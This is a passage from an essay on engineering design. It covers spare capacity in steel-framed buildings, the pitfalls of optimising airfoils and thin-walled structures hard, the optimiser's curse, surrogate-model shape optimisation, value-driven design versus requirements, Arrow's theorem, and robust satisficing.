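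A survey of 129 practitioners, most of them structural engineers in the UK, provides evidence for both explanations. In *Minimising energy in construction*, Orr, Drewniok and colleagues asked what capacity the engineers would choose for a single beam with a load effect of 200 kNm. Excluding a few answers below 200 kNm, the average was 224 kNm, a utilisation of 0.89. This utilisation is far higher than in real buildings, so caution about individual beams can explain only a small part of the slack. For a floor with many beams of different spans, the median engineer would have done only ten sets of calculations. The engineers' most common reason was that they would group similar beams.

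The engineers' most common reason for spare capacity was that the span, loading or layout might change before construction (30%), followed by "a bit of spare capacity just in case" (19%). Asked what most influences the design of a floor, 43% chose cost to the client, 29% ease of construction and 17% material consumption. People who answer a survey about material efficiency probably care about it more than most. They also misjudged their own work, with 55% agreeing that utilisation in their designs was normally close to 1.

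Utilisation ratios also depend on the assumed design load, which engineers often overestimate. *Reserve capacity and vertical extension potential in steel framed buildings* (Gillott, Davison and Densley Tingley, 2025) cites a review of 95 buildings whose designers had assumed an average floor load of 4.63 kN/m². Earlier surveys of occupied buildings found an average of 0.63 kN/m². A floor must also carry rare crowds, so average use is not a fair standard for safety, but Orr and colleagues cite measurements in which the load stayed below 2.63 kN/m² in 99.9% of cases.

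Gillott and colleagues also modelled the columns of 11,252 imaginary office frames. When they designed each frame as efficiently as the European code and the available sizes allowed, the columns had an average reserve of about 10%. Applying the code conservatively, or aiming for a utilisation of 0.8, raised this to more than 30%. The model estimates how much slack each practice could cause, but not how many engineers follow it.

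### What would separate the explanations?

The engineers might be accepting the first size that passes, minimising total cost, or keeping a personal limit such as 0.8. These explanations predict different responses to change:

| Change | Accepts the first size that passes | Minimises total cost | Keeps a personal limit of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel becomes much dearer | Little change | Utilisation rises | No change |
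| The same floor repeats on 20 storeys | Little change | Utilisation rises, because one design effort saves steel 20 times | No change |
| Software makes checking nearly free | Rises only if engineers raise their standards | Utilisation rises | Rises to 0.8 and stops |
| The client promises not to change the brief | Little change | Utilisation rises | Rises only if the limit was a guard against changes |

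The existing data are relevant to two of these rows. If engineers minimised total cost, larger buildings should have higher average utilisation, because they repeat the same beams more often. Moynihan and Allwood found no correlation between average utilisation and the number of beams, and Dunant and colleagues found none with the building's mass. With software, utilisation rose to just below 0.8, which best fits a personal limit. But a limit of 0.8 could also save money overall if late changes are frequent and expensive, so this result doesn't rule out minimising total cost.

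One building in the 2014 study is relevant to the last row. Its 35 beams came in no more than five sizes, yet their average utilisation was 0.90. Its engineer reported having enough time to design thoroughly and no late changes. In another building, the loads fell after the engineers had finished, too late for a redesign, and the beams averaged 0.44. Two small buildings are too few to settle the matter, but they show that repeating sizes doesn't always waste steel and that a stable brief may matter as much as good software.

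Better evidence would come from records of design hours, steel prices, fabricators' quotes and changes to the brief. Researchers could ask fabricators to price the same floor as designed and with the lightest beams that pass the design checks. If the lighter floor cost less even with the extra design time included, the original engineer wasn't minimising total cost. Researchers could also compare designs made before and after a sharp rise in the steel price, or count how often spare capacity prevented a redesign, as Dunant and colleagues suggest.

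Dunant, Drewniok and colleagues (2021) provide a partial test of whether engineers minimise cost. In *Good early stage design decisions can halve embodied CO2*, they compared real designs with hundreds of thousands of alternative floors that a computer model generated for each building. They judged the real designs "relatively efficient economically", but found that the right layout and type of floor could make a typical frame about 10–20% cheaper. Their cost model covers materials, fabrication and erection but not design fees, so the true saving is smaller.

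Whether engineers optimise also depends on whose costs they count. The design firm pays for its engineers' hours, and the client pays for the steel. A firm working for a fixed fee can reduce its own costs by stopping early, even if an extra day of design would save the client more than the day costs. Fabricators paid by the tonne have little reason to object to the extra steel. Total cost can therefore stay above its minimum even if each firm minimises its own costs.

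### Where weight is expensive

Aircraft designers have a much stronger reason to remove unused material. A common rule of thumb is that each hour of flight burns extra fuel equal to about 3% of any added weight. Over 60,000 flight hours, one extra kilogram would burn about 1,800 kg of fuel, which would cost €1,260 at €0.70 a kilogram, whereas the kilogram of steel in the floor example cost €2. Spending ten more hours of an engineer's time to save one kilogram would not be worthwhile for the floor, but could easily pay for itself on a wing that will be built several hundred times.

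Aircraft designers reduce weight while keeping to a fixed safety rule. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 test airframe until they broke, at 1.54 times the limit load. The rule required 1.5, so the utilisation ratio was 1.5/1.54 = 0.97. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 test airframe broke slightly below 1.5, and Airbus had to strengthen the wing design.

The wing's ratio of 0.97 can't be compared directly with the average of 0.40 for beams, because a test to destruction measures only the wing's weakest point. The most heavily loaded beam in a building may also have a ratio close to 1. But aircraft makers vary the thickness of a wing along its length to suit the local load, whereas an ordinary steel beam has the same cross-section throughout. Moynihan and Allwood cite a study that found a beam with a varying cross-section could be 30% lighter than a standard one. The utilisation ratio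 does not reflect this saving, because it measures only the point where the beam comes closest to failing a check.

Jet engine makers work similarly. They have to show that the casing can contain a broken fan blade, and they compete on fuel consumption while meeting that requirement.

Chip designers have gone furthest in automating the removal of slack. Every signal on a chip must arrive before the next tick of the clock, and engineers call the time left over "slack". Arriving early has no benefit, so design software finds paths with time to spare and replaces their fast transistors with slower ones that waste less power. It can do this for millions of paths, which no team could check by hand. The timing requirement is a threshold, like the required strength of a beam, but chip designers use the slack to minimise power because saving power is valuable and the checks take little effort.

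## What goes wrong when a design is optimised hard?

Aircraft and chip designers can trim slack closely because they know what it was for and can test what remains. An optimisation algorithm removes anything that its calculation doesn't show to be useful, so the design may lose something important that the calculation leaves out. Studies of airfoils and thin-walled structures show how this happens. A statistical effect also makes the design with the best calculated performance likely to do worse than calculated, even if the calculation is right on average.

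### Drela's airfoils

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used an algorithm to reduce the drag of an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed for the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. On such a slow wing, the air next to the surface flows smoothly at first, then lifts off, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. The pocket underneath, called a separation bubble, adds drag.

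Drela first minimised drag at a single lift coefficient, which measures lift adjusted for wing area, airspeed and air density. With no limits on the shape, the airfoil soon became too thin to build. He then fixed the angles of its front and rear edges, its tendency to pitch the nose down, and its thickness at two places. He needed several attempts to find suitable limits.

With these limits in place, the algorithm raised a bump on the surface that filled the bubble and cut the drag. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed a bigger bubble than before. At higher lift, the flow became turbulent too early and the wing stalled sooner. As the algorithm gained more variables to adjust, the range of lift in which the new airfoil was better shrank until it almost vanished.

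Drela next minimised a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, one at each end of the aircraft's expected range. The new airfoil had two bumps and was still worse in practice than the original. When he used six lift coefficients and 90 variables, the airfoil had six bumps. Its drag was lowest at the six sampled points and higher between them, though the airfoil seemed slightly better than the original over part of the range. Drela wrote of the algorithm's "almost devious cleverness", and thought that not even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen the result.

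Drela found a similar pattern in an airfoil for jet aircraft. Near the speed of sound, a shock wave forms above the wing and adds drag. He minimised drag at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound) while fixing the thickness at one place. The drag fell by 40%, but the wing became too thin elsewhere to hold a strong enough structure. He then replaced the thickness limit with a limit on the strain in the wing's main structural box. The computed drag coefficient fell by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock wave disappeared.

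But most of this improvement came at speeds near Mach 0.74. At lower speeds the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the original, because the flattened front of its upper surface produced a strong shock there. Optimising at four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 gave an airfoil that Drela considered an attractive improvement, although it had four slight bumps, a hollow on the underside and a rather thin rear edge.

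Drela suggested that engineers need to increase the number of sampled conditions in proportion to the number of design variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of this in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, for methods that sample a fixed set of speeds. Suppose an airfoil has 20 variables and the algorithm samples four speeds. At the optimum, some small changes in shape barely change the drag at any of the four speeds, because four conditions can't determine 20 variables. Some of these changes would lower the drag at a fifth speed, but the algorithm can't detect the improvement because it doesn't calculate drag there. Ruling this out takes at least 21 speeds, and each one adds computation to every step.

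### Failure modes that arrive together

A thin panel with stiffening ribs can bow as a whole, or its skin can buckle between the ribs. Suppose a panel would bow at a load of 200 but its skin would buckle at 150. An algorithm that minimises weight treats the extra resistance to bowing as waste, and moves material from the ribs to the skin until both happen at, say, 170. This raises the panel's calculated strength for its weight.

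The British engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned in 1974 that optimisation can be dangerous when it makes two forms of buckling occur at nearly the same load. Each form then makes the other worse. A slight bow in a panel puts more compression on part of the skin, which buckles early and makes the panel less stiff, so the panel bows further. The panel may then collapse well below the load at which either form would occur in a perfect panel. If the two loads are far apart, the panel can often carry more load after it first buckles.

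For many structures that become unstable after buckling, a formula by the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter estimates how much strength a small flaw costs:

strength ≈ perfect strength × (1 − S·θ^(2/3))

θ is the size of the flaw, such as the tilt of a column in radians, and S is the structure's sensitivity to it. With an illustrative S of 10, a tilt of 0.001 (one millimetre per metre) costs 10 × 0.01 = 10% of the strength. Even a tenth of that tilt costs about 2%, because the loss falls more slowly than the flaw does. Building more accurately is therefore a slow way to recover the strength.

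Suppose an optimised panel has a perfect strength of 110 and an S of 20, and a plainer panel of the same weight has a perfect strength of 100 and an S of 5. With a flaw of 0.001, the optimised panel carries 110 × 0.8 = 88 and the plainer one carries 100 × 0.95 = 95. The optimised panel is stronger only if the flaw is smaller than about 0.00045.

Some structures are less sensitive. Bushnell (1981) explains in *Buckling of Shells* that flat plates and simple columns usually remain stable after they buckle, but thin cylinders squeezed end to end do not, at least at first. A thin wall is much stiffer against squashing than against bending, so it can store a lot of energy in compression and release it suddenly as it folds.

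*On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) shows how the optimum changes when engineers account for flaws. Its example is a square column, fixed at its base, with a load on top. The engineer chooses the column's width and the strength of its steel, and the cost is proportional to strength times volume. A simple optimisation requires only that the column neither crush nor buckle under the load, with each limit checked separately. When both limits are met exactly, the paper's three example columns are 20, 15 and 10 times as tall as they are wide.

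However, compression reduces the steel's resistance to bending. Including this effect, the formulas of Kouhia and colleagues imply that even a perfectly straight column of this kind carries only about 62% of its design load. S is about 11 for the most slender of the three columns and 7 for the stockiest. A tilt of 0.001 reduces the most slender column's strength to about 55% of the design load, so a safety factor of 1.5 on the load would not have prevented its failure.

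Kouhia and colleagues then minimised both cost and sensitivity to flaws, and required the column to carry its load despite a tilt of 0.005. The best design always used the weakest steel allowed, which made the column as wide as possible.

The slender column was no cheaper than a wider one by the optimisation's measure of cost. A column 1.5 times as wide has 2.25 times the area, so it can use steel only 44% as strong and still resist the same crushing load at the same cost. Its calculated buckling load is about five times as high, and by the fuller formulas it carries 91% of the design load when straight, compared with 62% for the slender column. The simple optimisation rated the two columns equal because it left out the effects that make them differ. But the wider column weighs 2.25 times as much, which would rule it out in an aircraft, and the cost measure assumes that steel prices rise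 in proportion to strength, which real prices don't.

Hunt later helped to test optimised panels at the University of Bath. *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* (Butler, Lillico and colleagues, 2001) reports tests in which five aluminium panels were compressed until they collapsed. The panels had been designed with a program that calculates when a perfect panel starts to buckle. In every panel, different forms of buckling interacted in the final failure. The combination of overall bowing and buckling ribs was violent and unpredictable. It could happen even when the buckling skin had first pushed the panel the other way. The tests show that Thompson and Hunt's mechanism occurs in real metal, but five panels are too few to establish how much strength it usually removes.

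### The optimiser's curse

Even an accurate calculation has some error, and the design that scores best is often one whose error happens to be favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Suppose that 100 designs are equally strong, and that the estimate of each one's strength has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. As with the pump designs, the highest of the 100 estimates is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so it is about 12.5% too high. Searching a million equally strong designs raises the error to about 24% without finding a stronger one.

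In practice designs differ, and searching does find better ones. If their true strengths also vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the design with the highest estimate out of 100 will have an estimate about 18% above the average and a true strength about 9% above it. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this with Bayesian methods, which here means halving each estimate's distance from the average. In a correction to some of the figures in their original paper, they confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

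The correction can also change which design to choose. Suppose one design's estimate is 12% above average with an error of 10%, and another's is 9% above average with an error of 3%. The corrected figures are about 2% and 7%, so the engineer should choose the second design, because its estimate is much more precise.

Satisficing does not avoid the problem. If every design has a strength of 100 and the engineer requires 110, no design meets the requirement. But if her strength estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%, about one design in 44 will appear to meet it, and she will accept the first one she finds. If she checks only a few designs, she will probably find that none passes and look for a different approach, but if her software checks thousands, it will almost certainly find a false pass.

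### Is the optimiser to blame?

Drela blamed the problem he had set rather than the algorithm. The problem left out the drag at other lift coefficients, and the algorithm gave "the demonstrably correct answer" to it. Kouhia and colleagues' column supports his view, since the same kind of optimisation found a much safer design once they accounted for its flaws.

On this view, the way to fix a bad optimum is to formulate the problem better, and engineers who give up optimising lose its benefits without supplying the missing requirements. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge also left something out, and the bridge collapsed even though it met their requirements. An engineer who tests only a few shapes may never notice that her requirements are incomplete, whereas Drela saw this at once from the bumps. He also found optimisation useful for suggesting improvements when a designer has run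 out of ideas. He thought it suited problems that already involve many operating conditions, or in which other requirements leave little freedom over the shape.

Engineers have several ways to formulate problems better. Multi-point optimisation averages performance over several conditions, as Drela did. Robust optimisation looks for a design that performs well across a range of conditions, for example by improving the worst case. Reliability-based optimisation minimises weight or cost while keeping the reliability index β above a required value. Structural codes also close known gaps. For example, the European formulas for steel columns assume that a column is crooked by about a thousandth of its length.

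The proof by Li and colleagues covers only fixed sample points and fixed weights, so methods that vary either one can work with much less computing than the proof suggests. Li and colleagues tested two such methods on an airfoil with 20 variables, using four speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. One method moves the four speeds at random at every step, and the other keeps adjusting the weight given to each speed. Both avoided drag that was low only at the sampled speeds, whereas ordinary multi-point optimisation produced the expected dips in drag at its four speeds.

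But the airfoil with the dips still cut the average drag by 81%, compared with 70% for the method with adjusted weights and 83% for the one with moving speeds. Its drag was lower than the 70% design's throughout the range, so an uneven result can be better than a smooth one. These percentages are a poor guide to real wings, though, because the calculation ignored friction in the air.

The weakness in the defence of optimisation is that the engineer has to know what to add to the problem. Drela concluded that nobody can know the right objective and constraints at the outset "without an extensive experience base for closely related problems". He still worked by trial and error, but he revised the problem statement instead of the wing shape. This works well when the fault is visible, like a bump. A panel's sensitivity to flaws doesn't appear in a standard buckling calculation, so an engineer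 who had never heard of it would have no reason to add it.

### What current methods achieve

Engineers now often search with a machine-learning model that predicts the result of a flow simulation in about a second, so they can check far more designs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on about 17,000 simulations. They used it to reduce the average drag over six speeds of three airfoils, the one from Drela's jet example and two thinner versions of it. The model's error was about 1 drag count (0.0001 of drag coefficient) on airfoils from the test set, but it averaged between 4.5 and 27.5 counts on the airfoils the model ranked best.

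They then changed the objective. Instead of the model's predicted drag, the algorithm minimised the top of a range in which the model expected the true drag to lie, so designs with uncertain predictions scored worse. The table shows the average drag reduction, in counts, over five runs of each method that used a model:

| Airfoil | Found with full simulations | Model alone: predicted | Model alone: actual | Cautious model: predicted | Cautious model: actual |
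|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 33.5 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| A2 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| A3 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 |

The cautious model found airfoils that actually performed better in all three cases, and its errors were on average 39.6% smaller. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the remaining errors of 3 to 8 counts were still several times the test-set error.

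A penalty of this kind works only if the model correctly identifies where it is unreliable. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an invented example in which this fails. A model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, but it predicts a large gain from an option with few data, and the real gain is zero. Past data can't reveal the error, because the search moves the decision away from the region where the model was tested.

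Tests during the search can reveal when a model's high scores are unsupported. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for designing a wing with 38 variables. One method searched with a learned model, then ran full simulations of the 32 wings that the model ranked highest. Between 0% and 37% of these simulations gave a valid result, depending on how much lift the wing had to produce. Most of the others failed because the software couldn't build a usable grid around the wing or the flow calculation didn't settle. These failures don't prove that the wings were bad, but they left the model's high scores for these wings without any valid simulation to support them.

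Another method ran the same number of simulations one at a time, using each result to decide which shapes to generate next. At medium and high lift, 77% of its simulations gave valid results, and all ten runs ended with a valid wing. The method without feedback found a valid wing in four runs at medium lift and five at high lift, though those wings were slightly better, with a lift-to-drag ratio of about 33.2 at medium lift compared with 33.0. At low lift, the method with feedback still failed in four of ten runs.

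Researchers are also building margins into the search itself. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) requires a glider's lift to match its weight within 5% at three speeds, even at the edges of the model's 95% prediction range. In *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology* (2026), Kurt, Bük and colleagues maximise an airfoil's worst lift-to-drag ratio over a range of speeds and angles. Finding each candidate's worst case requires a separate search, so they accept an approximate answer.

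Even the robust methods leave some choices to the engineer. Kurt and colleagues excluded the requirement on the airfoil's pitching moment from their optimisation and checked it separately. They also cite a study which found that the choice between describing uncertainty by probabilities and by a simple range can change which design counts as robust. *ShapeBench* (2026), a set of test problems for optimisation methods, includes a worst-case objective over a fixed list of conditions. Li and colleagues showed that fixed lists leave the same gaps between conditions whether the algorithm minimises the average or the worst case.

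Researchers still use single-condition problems. Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025), in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions*, compared algorithms on three standard shapes, each at one speed and angle. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a wing that scores well on such a problem may not be good to fly. In one of their tests, none of the algorithms reached a strict optimum and they stopped when the improvements became small, so optimisation in practice often ends with a stopping rule too.

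### When is a margin cheaper than a better model?

An engineer who doubts a calculation can improve it or leave a margin. She pays to improve the calculation once, but pays for a margin in every copy of the product. Suppose her estimate of a part's strength may be 5% too high, 5% more material would make up the difference, and tests to check the estimate would cost €200,000. In a building with 50 tonnes of steel beams, the extra 2,500 kg costs €5,000 at €2 a kilogram, so the margin is much cheaper than the tests. In an airliner part that weighs 1,000 kg, the extra 50 kg would add about €63,000 to each aircraft's lifetime fuel bill, at the €1,260 per kilogram worked out earlier. For 300 aircraft this comes to almost €19 million, far more than the tests would cost.

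A safety margin can also cover the larger errors that come from searching many candidates. If software trims parts to an estimated safety factor of exactly 1.5, with an estimation error of 5%, and selects one from 100 equally good candidates, its estimate will be about 12.5% too high and its real factor will be about 1.5/1.125 = 1.33. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from 100 candidates to a million only doubles the overstatement, so a moderate margin can cover a very large search. If a few errors are much larger than a bell curve predicts, a large search will tend to find them, and no moderate margin will be enough. Testing the chosen design is then the better protection, and it usually costs far less than improving the model for every candidate.

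A margin does little to solve some of the other problems. Extra engine power would let an aircraft fly with Drela's one-point airfoil but would not reduce the airfoil's drag away from the sampled point, so sampling more conditions is better. If a panel's two forms of buckling occur at the same load, redesigning it so that they occur at different loads may add less weight than making it strong enough to tolerate its flaws.

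Engineers have the strongest reason to add a margin when they can't tell what their model leaves out, but the margin then helps only if the missing effect acts like a heavier load or a weaker part. Ordinary buildings have often had this protection by accident, since an average steel beam with a utilisation of 0.40 can lose a tenth of its strength without anyone noticing. Software that brings every beam's utilisation close to 1 removes this unplanned reserve, and the code's safety factor then has to cover errors that the reserve used to hide.

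## Should requirements be replaced by an objective to maximise?

Some engineers think requirements are the wrong starting point for design. They would give the designer one quantity to maximise, usually money or a measure based on money, and as few fixed limits as possible. A weight limit rules out a design that is one kilogram too heavy, whatever its price, and gives no credit for one that is a kilogram lighter than required, although few buyers value weight that way.

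### Design as a choice between gambles

Hazelrigg (1998), in *A Framework for Decision-Based Engineering Design*, treats design as decision-making and builds on the axioms of value theory, the mathematical theory of consistent preferences. In this approach, the designer estimates the probability of each outcome for each design and chooses the design with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the decision maker values an outcome, and it can reflect their attitude to risk.

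Suppose pump X would earn its maker $6 million for certain, while pump Y would earn either $15 million or nothing, with equal probability. Y earns more on average ($7.5 million). If the maker's utility is the square root of its earnings in millions, the expected utility is √6 ≈ 2.45 for X and 0.5 × √15 ≈ 1.94 for Y, so this cautious firm chooses X.

Hazelrigg holds that the axioms rule out popular methods such as Quality Function Deployment. A team using this method scores how much each technical feature contributes to each customer wish, then adds up the weighted scores. Nothing guarantees that the totals will rank the designs as the firm or its customers would.

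### A price instead of a limit

In a conventional project to build a large system, the chief engineers divide the system's requirements among the components, so each team has its own limits to meet. Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth proposed an alternative, value-driven design, in which each team tries to increase its component's contribution to a single measure of the whole system's value.

Suppose an aircraft programme sets weight limits for a seat team and a door team, and both just meet them. The seat team could remove another 10 kg for $1,000 per aircraft, while the door team would have to spend $50,000. Neither has any reason to remove more weight. If the chief engineer later needs to lose 10 kg and cuts both limits by 5 kg, the door team will spend about $25,000 on a saving that the seat team could have made for $500.

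Now suppose she drops both limits and announces that a kilogram is worth $1,400, close to the lifetime fuel cost worked out earlier. The door team knows that removing the last 10 kg to meet its old limit cost $40,000.

| Change | Effect on production cost | Value of the weight | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats lose 10 kg | $1,000 more | $14,000 | $13,000 |
| Doors lose 10 kg | $50,000 more | $14,000 | −$36,000 |
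| Doors regain 10 kg | $40,000 less | −$14,000 | $26,000 |

The seat team removes 10 kg and the door team adds 10 kg, so the aircraft weighs the same as before but costs $39,000 less.

The chief engineer could get the same result by moving 10 kg of weight allowance from the seats to the doors, but she would have to know what it costs each team to save weight. The seat team has a reason not to tell her, because the 10 kg it could easily save protects it if the seats get heavier later.

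In the 1990s, NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn combined fixed requirements with some freedom to optimise. Its instrument teams had fixed allowances of mass, power, data rate and money, but could trade them with each other. By the organisers' account, the total cost of the instruments grew by less than 1% and their mass fell by about 7%. That is a good result for a spacecraft, though we can't tell from one mission how much of it came from trading.

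A price works best for quantities that add up across the system, such as weight. Strength doesn't add up, because a stronger door can't make up for a weak wing. A price is also valid only for modest changes. If every team added weight, the aircraft might no longer be able to use short runways, and each kilogram would then cost far more than the fuel needed to carry it.

An error in the price also affects every team, whereas a badly set limit affects only the team it applies to. The figure of $1,400 is based on 60,000 hours of flight. If airlines retire the aircraft after 20,000 hours, each kilogram saved is worth about $470, and every team will have overspent on reducing weight.

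### Do requirements cause cost overruns?

Advocates of value-driven design point to cost overruns and delays in large programmes. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported that 96 major weapon programmes were together $296 billion over their first estimates and on average 22 months late. *Models for Value Driven Engineering Design* cites Collopy and Hollingsworth for the view that value models can help with delay, rework and cost.

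The overruns are weak evidence against requirements. Nearly all such programmes use requirements, so there are few others to compare them with. Low first estimates, which help a programme win approval, would also produce overruns under any design method.

The same audit found that development costs had grown by 72% on average in programmes that changed their requirements after development began, and by 11% in the others. An advocate of value-driven design could say that a price would let a design adapt without a new specification. A defender of requirements could answer that they work fairly well when the customer doesn't change them. Programmes in trouble may be more likely to change their requirements, so the gap doesn't show that the changes caused all the extra cost.

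There is little direct evidence for maximising an objective instead of setting requirements. *Models for Value Driven Engineering Design* describes value-driven methods as still in their infancy. *Application of Value-Driven Design to Commercial Aero-Engine Systems* applies the approach to jet engines. Cheung, Scanlan and colleagues wrote it with Collopy, Hollingsworth and an engineer from Rolls-Royce, which shows that a manufacturer took an interest, but it isn't an independent test. A proper test would give similar teams the same design problem, set limits for some teams and prices for others, and compare the finished designs.

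### Whose value?

Someone has to write the formula that every team maximises. In an MIT lecture, de Weck and Willcox point out that the objective could differ for the manufacturer, the airline and the flying public. Moore, in *Exploring the Impact of Value Function Uncertainty in Complex Engineered Systems*, writes that correct value functions are very difficult to create and that designers are often unsure what form theirs should take.

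Researchers have not agreed on a method either. *Models for Value Driven Engineering Design* lists Quality Function Deployment among the techniques for assessing value, but Hazelrigg's axioms exclude it.

Defenders of utility theory blame some of its problems on misuse. *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* lists several errors, including treating costs differently depending on their source. Suppose a designer gives manufacturing cost a weight of 0.7 and maintenance cost a weight of 0.3, although the same customer pays both. A change that saves $100 in manufacturing and adds $200 in maintenance then scores 70 − 60 = +10, so it looks like an improvement even though it costs the customer a net $100. The paper recommends first calculating a single value for each design and then applying a utility function to that value, so that attitudes to risk enter the calculation only once.

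This advice removes the inconsistency, but a consistent value function can still be wrong. It is then a proxy, like computed drag, and a thorough search will find designs that score well because of what the function leaves out.

### Arrow's theorem

Some design researchers doubt that there is any sound way to combine several criteria, citing a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining people's rankings into a group ranking. McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017) set out its conditions in *Impossible by design?*. The method must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. Any option must be able to win under some set of rankings. The group's order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two, and the method can't simply copy one person's ranking. Arrow proved that no method always meets all of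 these conditions when there are three or more options.

The difficulty appears in design if criteria take the place of voters. In this invented example, the figures are lifetime costs in thousands of dollars:

| Design | Weight | Production | Noise charges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 150 | 10 | 170 |
| B | 20 | 100 | 15 | 135 |
| C | 30 | 110 | 5 | 145 |

If design A beats B on weight and noise, B beats C on weight and production, and C beats A on production and noise, an engineer who prefers whichever design wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Design research programs* holds that weighing several features has the same form as voting. According to McComb and colleagues, Hazelrigg and Franssen apply Arrow's theorem to every decision with several criteria or several decision makers.

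Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, reply that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering design. They regard combining criteria as a different task from combining people's preferences. The difference matters because Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use only the order of the options, while the last column of the table also uses the size of the gaps between them. Once the engineer can express weight, production and noise in dollars, the circle disappears and B wins.

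But B is best only at these prices. If the noise charge were four times as high, the totals would be 200, 180 and 160, and C would be best. The airline and the people who live near the airport may disagree about that charge, which is the kind of problem Arrow studied. McComb and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think Arrow's theorem applies early in a project, while team members still disagree about what matters, and stops applying once they have agreed on how to measure it.

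Even where the theorem applies, it may have little practical effect. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, show that charts on which designers compare options in pairs give the same results as the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Suppose that three engineers rank three designs P, Q, R and two rank them Q, R, P. With two points for first place and one for second, Q wins with 7 points against 6 for P and 2 for R. If the team drops R, which came last, P beats Q by three votes to two. Dym and colleagues consider the theoretical consequences of this flaw devastating but doubt that the practical ones are. McComb and colleagues report their finding that such failures rarely affect the designs at the top of the list.

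A list of requirements avoids the theorem because it only separates designs that pass from those that fail, without ranking them. When no design passes, though, the team must decide which requirement to relax, and the disagreement returns.

### Requirements as contracts

A buyer can check whether a door meets a weight limit by weighing it, but she can't tell by inspecting it whether the supplier maximised its value, because that depends on designs the supplier never drew. Requirements also let firms work separately on parts that must fit together. A lower price doesn't make up for a door that is two centimetres too wide for its opening.

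A contract can control weight without a fixed limit by deducting $1,400 for every extra kilogram, which the buyer can check with the same scales it would use to enforce a limit. But a supplier who earns money for each kilogram removed will save weight by sacrificing anything the contract leaves unpriced, such as the life of the hinges. The contract therefore needs minimum standards for those qualities.

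Safety is harder to price than weight. Dangerous failures are so rare that a door with ten times the acceptable failure rate might operate for years without one. An inspector can, however, test before the first flight whether a structure withstands 1.5 times the limit load. Value-driven design can therefore replace many limits on weight and cost while keeping the safety factor.

### Robust satisficing

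Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, objects to maximising performance because every model of a design is wrong in ways the designer may be unable to imagine, so she can't rely on the best predicted performance. He proposes robust satisficing, in which the designer first decides what performance is good enough. She then works out how far her estimates could be wrong before each design falls short, and prefers the design that tolerates the largest error.

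His measure of robustness for a design q and a requirement r is

robustness(q, r) = the largest α for which q still meets r whenever the error is at most α

He applies it to a beam that is fixed at one end and carries a load along its length. The designer has an estimate of the load, but the true load may differ from it. For a given mass, the shape with the lowest peak stress is a straight taper from the fixed end to the tip. His formula for that shape's robustness, as a fraction of the estimated load, simplifies to

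robustness = permitted stress / predicted stress − 1

If the designer permits only the predicted stress, the robustness is zero and any overload breaks the requirement. If she permits 1.5 times that stress, the design can carry a load 50% above the estimate and still meet the requirement. The ratio of permitted to predicted stress is a safety factor, so in this example robust satisficing gives a new justification for using safety factors.

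If the designer can't raise the permitted stress, she can add material. Ben-Haim adds a layer of constant thickness and treats it as a safety factor. To survive a 50% overload, a beam 100 mm thick at its fixed end needs a layer of about 22 mm along its whole length, which is 45% more material. Thickening the taper in proportion gives the same protection with 22% more material, so finding the efficient shape is still useful to a designer who wants a margin.

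Ben-Haim also proves that a design with the best predicted performance has zero robustness if the requirement equals that prediction. As he acknowledges, the same is true of any design whose requirement equals its own predicted performance, so the result gives no reason to prefer a worse design. The reason comes from differences in how sensitive designs are to errors. Suppose that pump P has a predicted efficiency of 80% and loses 2 points for every 1% error in the expected flow, while pump Q has a predicted efficiency of 78% and loses only half a point. If the requirement is 74%, P tolerates an error of 3% and Q tolerates 8%, so the designer should choose Q. If the requirement is above about 77.3%, P is more robust.

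The method sets a threshold for performance but still maximises robustness. Without a limit on mass or cost, it would always lead to a thicker beam, as would a designer who cares only whether the beam holds.

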